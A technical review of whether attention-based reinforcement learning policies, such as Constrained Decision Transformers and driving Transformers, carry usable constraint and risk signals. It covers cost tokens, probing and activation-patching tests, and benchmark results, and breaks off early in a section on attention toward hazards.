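# Interpreting constraint and risk signals in attention-based reinforcement learning policies

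## What are constraint and risk signals, and where could an attention-based policy carry them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a simulated car or a robot arm, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. The function that turns observations into actions is the policy, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Training tries to raise the return, which Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

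$$g = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula does not forbid any action, so if passing dangerously close to a cyclist earns more reward, the agent will learn to do it unless someone penalizes or forbids it.

Many recent policies are Transformers, whose attention layers compute how much each piece of the input contributes to the processing of the others. These numbers are easy to plot. When a driving policy's attention is concentrated on a pedestrian, the plot can seem to show why the policy brakes. Defining the signals we hope to find helps us judge whether it does. A constraint signal is information inside the policy about what a limit is, how much of a budget remains, or whether a violation has occurred. A risk signal is information inside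 the policy about how likely or how near a harmful outcome is.

### Limits, and the price of breaking them

The usual formal treatment of limits is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while keeping throughput high. The designer attaches a second number to each step, the cost, and keeps it separate from the reward. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the problem is

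$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $d$ is the limit. Suppose a car incurs a cost of 1 at every step it spends within two metres of another road user. With $d = 10$ and no discounting, the policy may average ten such steps per drive.

Learning algorithms mostly handle this by turning the limit into a price. The Lagrangian form, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is

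$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\pi} \left[ J_r(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_c(\pi) - d \right) \right]$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training procedure that alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$ based on the policy's current cost. If the limit is 10 and the cost is 14, $\lambda$ rises, and the next policy update will give up more reward to reduce cost by one unit. If the cost is 6, $\lambda$ falls, possibly to zero, where cost no longer affects the policy update.

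The term $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy, so while $\lambda$ is fixed, the policy learns from an adjusted reward, $r - \lambda c$. The limit $d$ affects the policy only by changing $\lambda$, which is part of the training procedure. Training with two different limits produces two different networks, but neither network has to contain a representation of its limit, such as the number 10, that someone inspecting it could find.

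The Lagrange multiplier also changes during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that the ordinary multiplier update oscillates and overshoots, which leads to violations while the agent is still learning. They compared the update to a controller that reacts only to accumulated error, and damped it by adding terms for the current violation and its rate of change. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) starts from policy updates that are guaranteed in theory to improve the return while satisfying the constraints, and its practical algorithm approximates them. The networks it trained had thousands of parameters and approximately satisfied their constraints.

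The constraint $J_c(\pi) \le d$ limits only the expected cost. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the expectation is over starting states and random disturbances, as is standard. A policy that incurs no cost in nine of every ten drives and a cost of 100 in the other therefore has an expected cost of 10, which meets a limit of 10. A designer who cannot accept that one drive needs a different constraint. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one that must hold at every step, $h(x_t) \le 0$ for all $t$, where the function $h$ is at or below zero only in safe states. This constraint has no budget to use up, so it would make no sense to search the policy for a representation of the remaining budget.

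### Risk is something else

A constraint is a limit that somebody sets, while risk is a property of a situation, or of how a policy behaves across many situations. On an empty road, a policy may have nearly spent its cost budget while nothing threatens anyone. When a child is on a crossing ahead, the risk is high whether or not anyone has imposed a limit. Changing the limit can change a policy's behaviour even on the same kind of road. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) trained a policy on recorded data to drive on a simulated highway. Under a restrictive budget, the policy kept large following distances and left the highway entirely. Under a looser budget, it kept moving forward and still respected the following distances.

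For driving, the most common measure of momentary risk is time-to-collision: the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, compute it for each nearby road user $j$ as

$$\mathrm{TTC}(j) = \frac{d_j - g_j}{\max(\dot d_j, \varepsilon)}$$

where $d_j$ is here the distance between the two centres, $g_j$ the smallest safe separation given the sizes of the two bodies, $\dot d_j$ the closing speed, and $\varepsilon$ a small positive number that prevents division by zero. They take the smallest value in the scene and convert it into a score from 0 to 1, with 0 for three seconds or more and 1 for a collision now. With centres 20 metres apart, a 5-metre allowance and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, time-to-collision is 1.5 seconds and the score is 0.5. The assumption of constant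 motion limits what the measure can register. A pedestrian who stands at the kerb and is about to step out is on no collision course until the first step.

Conditional value at risk is the average outcome in the bad tail. At the 90 per cent level, it is the mean cost over the worst tenth of drives. The policy from the earlier example, with nine harmless drives and one with a cost of 100, has an expected cost of 10 and a conditional value at risk of 100. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that a risk-constrained problem can limit this measure instead of expected cost, so that the limit covers rare, severe events.

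Time-to-collision has a value at every moment, so a researcher can compare it with the attention weights at that moment. Conditional value at risk, as used in such a limit, describes a whole distribution of drives, so a policy could satisfy a strict tail limit without ever representing the tail.

### What an attention layer computes

A Transformer works on a list of tokens, each represented by a vector. Depending on the design, a token may stand for a nearby car, a patch of an image, a past action or a target reward. From every token's vector an attention layer computes three further vectors, through matrices fixed in training: a query, a key and a value. Stacking these into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives scaled dot-product attention:

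$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The layer computes a score for each token by taking the dot product of one position's query with the token's key and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The division helps keep training stable. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Each weight determines how much of a token's value vector goes into the update of the query's position.

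Suppose a position scores a pedestrian at 2, the car ahead at 1 and a point on the road edge at 0. The attention weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the pedestrian's score rises to 3 and the other scores stay the same, the pedestrian's weight rises to 0.84 and the car's falls to 0.11, although nothing about the car has changed. A drop in attention to one object may therefore reflect only a higher score for another. The weights also don't show what the value vectors contain, and an uninformative vector contributes little even when its weight is large.

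A layer usually runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. Averaging attention maps over heads can hide a head that behaves quite differently from the others. The network stacks many of these layers. In each one, as Agarwal and colleagues describe, a residual connection adds the result of the attention step to the old vector, then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately and its output is added too. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After a few layers, the position that began as "pedestrian" also holds information from the car, the road and the traffic light. An attention map from a late layer is therefore harder to read than one from the first layer, because it refers to these mixtures instead of to single objects in the input.

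### Three designs

Where a policy could represent a limit or a hazard depends on what its tokens are. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design that treats a recorded episode as one sequence, with three tokens for each step $t$. In order, these are the return-to-go $\hat R_t$, which is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode, the state $s_t$, and the action $a_t$. The network receives the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens ($K = 30$ for most of the Atari video games in the paper). It learns to predict the action at each state token by reducing the gap between the predicted and recorded actions. The method is a form of offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of episodes.

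To run the policy, the operator enters a target return as the first token. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just earned from this target. A causal mask sets the attention weights on future tokens to zero. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) explains that, in the same architecture, the prediction of $a_t$ can use all returns-to-go and states up to step $t$ and all earlier actions. The target is thus a separate token that a researcher can find and change. In the original version, the target covers only reward, and no token represents cost.

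The second design spreads the tokens across space. The driving agents that Benabdelouahad and colleagues study encode the scene as 280 tokens at each moment: 5 for the agent's own car, 40 for the eight nearest road users over five time steps, 200 for points on the road, 25 for traffic lights and 10 for waypoints on the planned route. Sixteen learned query vectors attend to all 280 tokens, and four further layers refine the result. The agents learned their policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator built on recorded real traffic. Their attention maps are unusually easy to label, since a weight on tokens 5 to 44 is a weight on other road users. But no token represents a rule, so any information the policy has about limits must be in its weights or in later activations.

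The third kind is a vision-language-action model, built by taking a model trained on images and text and teaching it to output movements, mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes the input as a camera image, readings of the robot's joints and limbs, and a written instruction; the output is a short run of future actions. A constraint could be part of the instruction ("keep the cup away from the laptop"), while a hazard would appear in the image, spread over many tokens. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that in the robot models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, attention layers carry the instruction to the component that produces the movements. The study intervenes directly after those layers to locate the instruction's effect.

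### How a constraint gets into a policy, or stays out of it

A policy's architecture determines where it could carry a constraint signal. Whether it carries one depends on how the designer imposed the constraint, and there are four common ways to do that.

1. A penalty in the reward. In the simplest of the three reward schemes that Benabdelouahad and colleagues compare, the agent loses 1 for a collision, 1 for leaving the road and 1 for running a red light. The fullest scheme also subtracts $0.2 \cdot \max(0, 1 - \mathrm{TTC}/1.5)$, so a time-to-collision of 0.75 seconds costs 0.1 at that step. There is a price here and no limit.

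2. An input token. The designer gives the policy the limit, or what is left of it, as part of its input. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings sequence models to the offline case, in which a fixed set of recorded episodes must yield a policy whose expected cost stays at or below a threshold. In such models a cost-to-go token, the cost still allowed from the current step on, can sit beside the return-to-go. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, add a risk budget to the state itself.

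3. A cost critic used only in training. A critic is a network that estimates future reward or cost and so tells the policy which way to improve. The implementation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) has one network for the policy and two separate ones for the critics, all of them plain feed-forward networks without attention.

4. A filter outside the network. A separate program checks or replaces the policy's actions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) keeps a running total of the cost and hands control to a cautious backup policy when the budget requires it. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025) puts a wrapper around a pole-balancing task and reports zero violations without any change to the learning algorithm.

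A method can combine these routes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues pair their risk budget with a shield that uses a learned cost critic to adjust the policy's action probabilities.

Of the four, only the input token guarantees that the limit is present in the network while the policy runs, though the policy's actions may still not depend on it.

A penalty applies only during training, and the disposition it leaves in the policy may be quite crude. Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest that their agent with the time-to-collision penalty had internalised a "surveillance habit", directing attention to other road users even in safe stretches of the drive. This habit may make the agent safer, but it is not a representation of a rule about cars, so a researcher who searches the activations for such a rule may find nothing even if the method is sound.

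The cost critic may hold the system's best forecast of future cost, but nobody deploys the critic itself. The policy learned from that forecast and may have formed a rough one of its own, though training doesn't require it to. If the policy and critic share layers, more of the critic's forecast may carry over to the policy.

A filter added after training does not change the policy's weights or its activations for a given observation, so no map, probe or intervention inside the network can reveal the constraint, even though the car obeys it. If the filter already runs during training, it can have some influence on the policy through the agent's experience. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, for instance, the signal that follows a handover encourages the agent to find policies that outperform the backup. This may well shape the agent's behaviour near the limit, but it does not put the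 limit into the network.

### Correlated, decodable, used

Studies make claims of very different strength about constraint and risk signals in a policy, and an example helps to distinguish them. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) renders pedestrians and parked cars into real driving scenes, so each edited scene has an original without the obstacle. In one variant, a pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second and reaches the car's path after half a second to two seconds. In the same situation, a hypothetical agent with an encoder over scene objects brakes when the pedestrian steps out.

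The weakest claim is that attention correlates with risk, so that the weight on the pedestrian's token rises as time-to-collision falls. Anyone with access to the weights can check this. The correlation could hold even if the agent is braking for the red light at the same crossing, or because the car ahead has slowed.

A stronger claim is that the risk is decodable. To test this, the researcher freezes the policy, records its activations over many scenes, and trains a probe, a small and usually linear model, to predict a chosen quantity from them. If the probe correctly predicts whether the pedestrian will be in the lane one second later, on scenes not used in training, the activations contain that information, though the policy may not use it.

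Explaining the braking requires showing that the policy uses the information, meaning that changing it inside the network changes the action as predicted. We can test this by taking the run with the pedestrian and replacing the activation at the pedestrian's position with the one from the paired run without a pedestrian. If the agent now drives on, and a similar substitution at the position of an irrelevant parked car makes no difference, the braking depended on the pedestrian. The parked car check is worthwhile because interventions can have unintended effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) accepts predictable change under intervention as the mark of a causal feature, but warns that pushing activations in a chosen direction can also activate unintended features correlated with it.

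Testing for a constraint signal requires a different contrast from the one used for risk, because an agent that brakes for people and an agent that brakes because its cost budget is nearly used up look the same from the outside. A researcher could keep the pedestrian in the same place, change only the network's internal representation of the remaining budget, say from 10 to 0, and check whether the agent brakes earlier.

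A network does not always use the information that can be decoded from its activations. Huang and Chang (2025) give an example in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision Transformer to count simple black shapes in an image, up to ten, until it made no errors. They then used activation patching, transplanting activations between pairs of images, such as one with two shapes and one with a single shape. In the middle layers, transplanting the activation of a shape present in both images could flip the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count only poorly from such positions. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from the same kind of position with over 90 per cent accuracy, but transplants there had no effect.

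The mismatch also appeared in the summary token, from which the network reads its answer. A probe could decode the count from this token by the middle layers, but only transplants in the final layers changed the output. The patterns held across 20 image pairs. The network is small and its task is artificial, with no actions or reward, so these results don't show how often driving policies have the same mismatch. They do show that a successful probe doesn't prove that a network uses the information the probe decodes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction for vision-language-action models between identifying information with a probe and establishing its causal relevance, which requires an intervention.

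Studies of actual policies tend to stop short of the third claim, or to test it for something other than a limit. Benabdelouahad and colleagues deliberately report only correlations and say they do not claim that attention explains decisions. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) edited a driving policy's internal prediction of where another car would go. For the policy trained by reinforcement learning, the plan that a probe decoded from later layers shifted in 37 of 58 cases, but the study does not report whether the steering or braking also changed. *Prism* (2026) measures the action itself. In a board-game agent trained by reinforcement learning, replacing the concept assigned to a position changed the chosen move in 69.4 per cent of 2,500 trials. Those concepts concern how to play rather than limits, and the study counted whether the move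 changed without predicting which move should follow.

Part of the reason is that the field is small. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found relatively little interpretability work of any kind on robotics. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and reports that counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to differ for the agent to act otherwise, are under-represented. Almost no studies test whether a policy uses constraint information. Jeon and colleagues altered the expected position of a car, the *Prism* experiment altered a game concept, and Huang and Chang altered a count of shapes. None of them changed a cost limit, a remaining budget or a registered violation inside a policy and then measured what the agent did.

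## When the cost limit is an input, can its effect on the action be traced?

Some policies receive the cost limit as one of their tokens. This makes half of the missing experiment easy, because an operator can change only the limit and watch what the policy does. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that made this common. Like the Decision Transformer, the resulting policy learns only from recorded episodes and takes its target as input.

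### Four tokens per step

The Decision Transformer uses three tokens per step, and the constrained version adds a fourth. In order, they are the return-to-go $R_t$, the cost-to-go $C_t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. During training, both targets come from hindsight. The cost-to-go is the sum of all costs that the recorded agent went on to incur:

$$C_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} c_{t'}$$

If a recorded robot incurred costs of 1, 0 and 3 in its first three steps and 6 more before the end, its cost tokens start 10, 9, 9, 6. The network receives the last $K$ steps and outputs a bell curve over possible actions, with a mean and a spread. Training minimises

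$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) - \lambda H[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)]\right]$$

where $o$ stands for the tokens in view. The first term shrinks as the policy gives more probability to the action in the recording. The second rewards a wider spread of actions, measured by the entropy $H$. The $\lambda$ here is only the weight on that entropy bonus and has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier. No term in the loss penalises cost or mentions a limit, so cost can shape the policy only through the token.

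When the policy runs, nobody knows the future cost, so the operator enters a budget instead. After each action the program subtracts the cost just incurred:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t$$

If the budget is 10 and the first three steps incur costs of 1, 0 and 3, the remaining budget becomes 9, 9 and then 6, and the policy chooses its fourth action with a 6 in the cost token. (In the datasets of Liu and colleagues each step costs 0 or 1; the 3 makes the subtraction easier to follow.) The subtraction happens outside the network, so a researcher shouldn't expect to find a running total computed inside the policy.

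The token also changes meaning between training and use. In training, a 6 is the exact cost of the rest of the episode, but in use it is the most that the operator allows. If the next step then costs 7, the token drops to −1, because the published procedure sets no floor. Costs are never negative, so no training episode contains that value. The policy is therefore extrapolating once it has exceeded the limit, which is when a working constraint signal would matter most.

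Liu and colleagues found that adding the token did not by itself keep the policy within its cost budget. Across five simulated robot tasks with a budget of 10, a plain Decision Transformer with a cost token averaged 4.42 times the budget, or about 44 per episode. Much of that excess came from one task, in which a car must run fast without exceeding a speed limit or crossing a boundary. The policy incurred 11.83 times the budget there, but it also exceeded the budget on the other four tasks. The full method averaged 0.72 times the budget.

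Most of the difference from the plain version came from two changes. First, the full method outputs a bell curve over actions instead of a single action. Removing this randomness raised its average cost to 4.55, again mainly because of the running car. Second, the full method adds training examples for requests that can't be met. Suppose the operator asks for a return of 80 with a cost limit of 10, but the best recorded episode within that limit had a return of 60 and a cost of 7. The method copies that episode into the training data, adding 20 to every return token and 3 to every cost token, which trains the policy to fall back on the best safe behaviour. The cost token also behaves like a limit in these copies, because it starts at 10 while the episode's actual cost is only 7. Without them, the average cost was 1.54.

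All these variants have a cost token, yet their average costs range from 0.72 to 4.55 times the budget. The presence of the limit in the input is therefore a very poor predictor of whether the policy will stay within it.

### Changing the token and nothing else

An explicit cost token still allows the cleanest available test of a constraint signal, because the operator can change the cost limit without changing anything in the scene. The effect of a hazard, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, is harder to isolate because the scene also contains other reasons to brake.

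The test has two parts. The first compares the network's distributions over the next action when it is given the same recorded history with a generous budget and with a strict one. Only the budget token changes, so any difference comes from it. This part is needed because a difference in realised cost can build up in many ways once two runs have reached different states. The second part compares the realised costs of whole episodes run from the same starting states under each budget. It is needed because small changes in each action may not add up to compliance. For example, a policy might slow down slightly under a budget of 2 and still incur a cost of 9.

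Changing "only the token" takes care because the cost-to-go appears once for every step in the policy's context. In the example, the policy receives 10, 9, 9, 6. Overwriting the last number with 1 gives 10, 9, 9, 1, which implies that the third step cost 8 instead of 3, so the edit changes a past cost as well as the budget. To change the budget alone, the researcher has to subtract 5 from every cost token, giving 5, 4, 4, 1.

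The same arithmetic shows that most of these tokens are redundant, since the latest one and the past costs determine the rest. *Decoupling Return-to-Go* (2026) makes this argument for return tokens, holding that only the most recent one should matter for the action. This redundancy makes a cost signal harder to trace, because the network can still recover the budget from the other cost tokens when one is deleted.

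A good test would also include a situation in which incurring cost brings no extra reward, such as leaving the safe area on an empty track. Given a cost budget of 10 there, the policy will incur no cost if it treats the budget as a limit, but it may well leave the safe area if it treats the budget as a forecast to match.

### Target cost against actual cost

Published experiments mostly carry out the second part of the test. Liu and colleagues fixed the target return, varied the target cost and recorded the cost the policy incurred, averaging over 20 episodes for each of three training runs. The incurred cost rose with the target and stayed below it, but levelled off once the target exceeded the highest cost in the training data. They also trained a simpler policy by plain imitation, with the target cost attached to the state. This policy adapted to targets within the range of the training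 data, but beyond that range its cost rose sharply in the running-car task and its reward fell in other tasks.

Such a sweep is an intervention on the input, so it shows that the cost token affects behaviour. But the return token can also affect cost. When Liu and colleagues held the target cost fixed and raised the target return, the version without the relabelled episodes incurred increasing cost until it exceeded the limit. A policy can therefore exceed the cost limit because it is following its return token, even if it responds correctly to its cost token.

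Later tests gave worse results. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) plots target cost against actual cost for trained Constrained Decision Transformers, with the target return set to that of the best recorded episode. If a policy matched its target costs, its results would lie on the diagonal. One policy exceeded its targets, another stayed far below them, and a third exceeded some and stayed far below others. The actual cost did respond to the target-cost token, but setting the token to 10 did not reliably produce a cost of 10, or even keep the cost at or below 10.

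Wachi and colleagues also derived how large the gap should be. Write $z$ for the pair of targets (return and cost), $J$ for the pair of actual expected values, $H$ for the length of an episode and $n$ for the number of recorded episodes. Their theorem says roughly that

$$J \approx z + \frac{H^2}{\sqrt{n}}\,\mathcal{F}(z)$$

plus a small bias and a remainder that vanishes faster than the main term as data accumulate. $\mathcal{F}$ is a random function, a draw from a Gaussian process, and under suitable conditions it is smooth. Four times as many episodes should halve the main error, while episodes twice as long should quadruple it. The result assumes that the environment is almost deterministic and that the recorded data include outcomes like the one requested, along with several technical conditions on the network.

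If similar targets produce similar errors, a few cautious trials can predict how the policy will respond to untried targets. The paper's method does not change the trained network. It searches for targets that earn a high return while keeping the actual cost below the threshold with high probability. An operator who wants a cost of at most 10 may therefore enter 7. This is sensible engineering, but it complicates interpretation, because a researcher who decodes "7" from the policy's activations has found the target the operator entered, not the limit of 10 that the system enforces.

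### A limit that the training treats as a target

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* attributes a policy's misses, both above and below the requested cost, to the training loss. Maximum-likelihood training teaches the policy to match the requested cost just as it matches the requested return, although cost only has to stay under the limit.

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, the trained policy would be

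$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(F(s) \mid s, a)}{P(F(s) \mid s)}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the mixture of behaviour in the recordings and $F(s)$ is the requested pair of return and cost. The policy takes the recorded behaviour and favours whichever actions most often led to exactly the requested outcome.

Suppose a robot at a narrow doorway can either slow down or rush, and both options earn the same return. In the recordings, it did each half the time. After slowing down, 90 per cent of episodes ended with a total cost of 2 and 10 per cent with a cost of 10. After rushing, 30 per cent ended at 10 and the rest at 20. The operator enters a budget of 10. Slowing down never exceeds that, so a policy that treated the budget as a limit would always slow down. The formula gives slowing down a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 and rushing a weight of 0.5 × 0.3, so the policy rushes three times out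 of four. The cost token affects the policy's choice, but the policy still exceeds the budget in most of the episodes in which it rushes.

So even when changing the token changes the action as predicted, the policy may not be using the number as a limit. Only a comparison like the one with the doorway can show whether it is.

The paper also proves a bound on the gap between target and outcome that grows with $\frac{1}{\alpha_F} + 2$, where $\alpha_F$ is the smallest probability that a recorded episode from a given start had exactly the requested return and cost. If one in ten recorded episodes matches the request, the factor is 12. If one in a hundred does, it is 102. Episodes with high return and low cost are rare in most datasets, so the guarantee is weakest for the request people most want to make. The cost half of the theorem, as printed, limits how far the actual cost can fall below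 the target, but safety requires a limit on how far it can rise above the target.

The proposed remedy gives recorded episodes with high return and low cost more weight in the training loss, and adds a bonus for actions with high estimated return and a penalty on estimated future cost. The penalty becomes stricter whenever the estimated cost exceeds a reference level. On a public benchmark, with costs scaled so that the limit equals 1 and averaged over three cost limits, the remedy reduced the Constrained Decision Transformer's cost from 1.09 to 0.95 on one group of robot tasks, from 0.77 to 0.68 on a second group, and from 0.95 to 0.71 on simulated driving. Average returns rose in all three. However, on one task, in which a car circles inside a boundary, cost rose from 1.78 to 2.14.

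This remedy can make the constraint signal harder to trace. The penalty acts during training, and its reference level is the same whatever the value of the cost token. Some of the resulting caution is probably stored in the weights and would remain even if the operator set a very high cost limit. A policy trained this way may stay within its limits more reliably but depend less on the cost token.

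### A budget for traffic delay

*Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* trains a Decision Transformer on recorded simulations to set the traffic lights along an ambulance's route, then adds a cost-to-go token for the delay to other drivers. The study ran every combination of three return targets and three cost budgets for 100 episodes on a grid of 16 intersections. The budgets range from 0, the strictest, to −100, the loosest.

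Under the strictest budget, the average delay for other drivers stayed between 5.2 and 5.8 seconds per vehicle, whatever the return target. Under the loosest budget, delay was 14.2 seconds with the most aggressive return target and 8.4 with the most conservative. Ambulance travel time stayed between 82 and 94 seconds in all nine combinations. Both tokens therefore affect delay, but the return token has little effect when the budget is strict.

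The study's explanation is that the budget governs how the green corridor forms, while the return target governs how aggressively the ambulance gets priority. It describes the budget as an explicit ceiling on disruption. A policy that tracked the budget would have to respond to what was left of it, for instance by holding back once the first few intersections had used most of it. The nine averages can't show whether this happens, because the experiment varied only the starting value. A policy could produce the same table by using that value to set how gentle or aggressive it is and ignoring every later update. One test would be to stop subtracting from the budget halfway through an episode and see whether the lights change differently from then on.

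There are also reasons to doubt the numbers. If the cost is cumulative delay, as the study describes it, a literal limit of 0 would allow no delay, yet the drivers still waited more than five seconds. The study describes the sweep as preliminary and in need of a formal analysis of violations. It also reports an average travel time of 88.6 seconds for its main model, even though it gives 120 seconds as the minimum for a route of average length with every light green.

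### Several limits at once

Real tasks usually have more than one limit, and the limits can conflict. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots from recordings under up to three limits: stay within bounds or avoid collisions, don't go too fast, and don't go too slow. A Constrained Decision Transformer given one cost token per limit was tested on nine tasks with slightly unfamiliar combinations of budgets. It broke at least one limit in every task, and the worst of its costs averaged 1.85 times the budget. It also earned the highest reward of the four methods in that comparison.

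CORMA adds a stage between the budgets and the action. For each limit, a separate small network, called an expert, takes only that limit's remaining budget as input and predicts a bell curve of realistic returns. A router weights each expert using the current state and the share of each budget that remains. The method then multiplies the weighted curves together, so experts whose predictions have lower variance count for more. If the collision expert predicts a return of 60 with a variance of 4, the speed expert predicts 80 with a variance of 16, and the router weights them equally, the combined prediction centres on 64, much closer to the collision expert's prediction. CORMA draws a target return from the combined curve and passes it, with all the cost tokens, to the network that picks the action.

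On the nine tasks, CORMA's worst cost averaged 0.97 and stayed within the limits every time. The average was 1.48 for a version with the same action network but no experts or router, and 1.20 for a version with the experts and router but a Transformer as the action network. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing a target return that fits the budgets. In such a system, a limit affects the action directly through its cost token and indirectly through the target return, and the indirect effect may well be stronger. Changing the cost tokens while holding the target return fixed, and then doing the reverse, would test this.

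CORMA's action network has no attention weights to study because it is a Mamba network, which reads the sequence in order and carries a running summary forward. But Ni and colleagues also trained a Transformer in the same role, and compared the two while varying how many past steps each received. The comparison covers only the action network, and its results are averaged over three tasks with three cost limits each. The figures below give the worst cost as a multiple of its budget.

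| Steps in view | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.44 | 2.21 |
| 15 | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| 30 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1.93 | 0.94 |
| 60 | 2.24 | 0.97 |

More history made both networks safer up to 30 steps. Beyond that, the Transformer got steadily worse, and it didn't stay within the limits at any history length. Mamba stayed within them from 40 steps on.

Ni and colleagues attribute the poor results at short lengths to a lack of information about the long-term effects of actions, and credit Mamba with preserving safety-relevant information over long stretches. The experiment measured reward and cost, so both explanations are conjectures about what happens inside the models. The results do rule out the simple account that a policy reads its remaining budget and acts on it, because the current budget is in the input at every length, yet performance varied. With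 three limits, half of all tokens are cost tokens. At 60 steps the Transformer had about 180 of them, far more than at 30 steps, but it kept to the limits much less well.

### Why a policy might ignore its token

This sort of problem has been documented for longer with return tokens. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reported that the target return often has little influence on a Decision Transformer's actions, and attributed this to the small share of attention that the return tokens receive. How far attention weights can support this explanation is a separate question, but the problem is observable in behaviour because the return achieved differs from the one the operator requested.

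The composition of the training data can produce the same symptom. In the traffic study, a model trained only on expert recordings took 118.5 seconds to get the ambulance through, against 88.6 for a model trained on a mixture of expert, noisy and random behaviour. The study's explanation is that expert episodes all have similar returns, so the network can't learn anything from the token. Cost tokens should be open to the same failure if every recorded episode has about the same cost, because the network can then predict the recorded actions equally well without using the budget.

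Even when trained on varied data, the network could learn to continue the pattern of past actions and give the cost token little weight. Liu and colleagues collected their episodes from an agent whose cost limit they gradually raised. An agent trained under a loose limit presumably moves differently from one trained under a strict limit, and a few dozen past actions might be enough to tell which one produced them. The network could then continue in the same style. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the Transformer's decline with longer histories. The first part of the token test would reveal this behavior, because a change of budget should then affect the next action less as the visible history gets longer.

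### The path inside the network

None of these experiments altered the path from cost token to action inside a trained policy. Liu and colleagues remove parts of the training method but keep the token. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* removes terms from its loss, and Ni and colleagues remove the experts. The traffic study comes closest. It deleted the return tokens and trained a new network from scratch, and the ambulance's travel time rose from 88.6 to 112.3 seconds. This shows that the tokens help a network learn, but not how a network trained with them gets from token to action, because the new network may have learned a different way to do the task.

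The missing experiment starts with two runs of the policy on the same history, a generous one with cost tokens 10, 9, 9, 6 and a strict one with 5, 4, 4, 1. The generous run is then repeated with the activations at the cost positions replaced by those from the strict run, one layer at a time. In the earliest layer, this should turn the generous action into the strict one, since it amounts to changing the input. At some later layer it should stop working, because attention has by then moved the budget information to the position from which the network reads its action. The transfer happens at the layer where the effect fades at the cost positions and appears at the action position.

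A second intervention can then test individual attention heads by setting one head's weights on the cost tokens to zero, rescaling its other weights to add up to 1, and checking whether the action still differs between the two budgets. Doing the same with the return tokens serves as a control. The earlier state positions should be tested too, since they may contain information about the budget from several steps ago, which can affect the action even when attention to the cost tokens is blocked. The networks are small enough to test every head. The traffic study's basic model has sixteen, four in each of its four layers.

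## Does attention move toward hazards as risk rises?

Most driving policies have tokens for the objects in the scene but no cost token that an operator can change. A researcher can record the attention weight on each object as a drive becomes more dangerous and check whether the weight on other road users rises as time-to-collision falls. This correlation is the weakest kind of evidence for a risk signal, and even it is easy to measure incorrectly.

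### What the early plots showed

The idea predates the current driving Transformers. In *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, Leurent and Mercat (2019) trained an agent to cross a simulated four-way intersection. The agent can only speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Its reward is 1 for each step at maximum speed and −5 for a collision. In its attention layer, the only query comes from the agent's own car and is compared with every vehicle in view, including that car.

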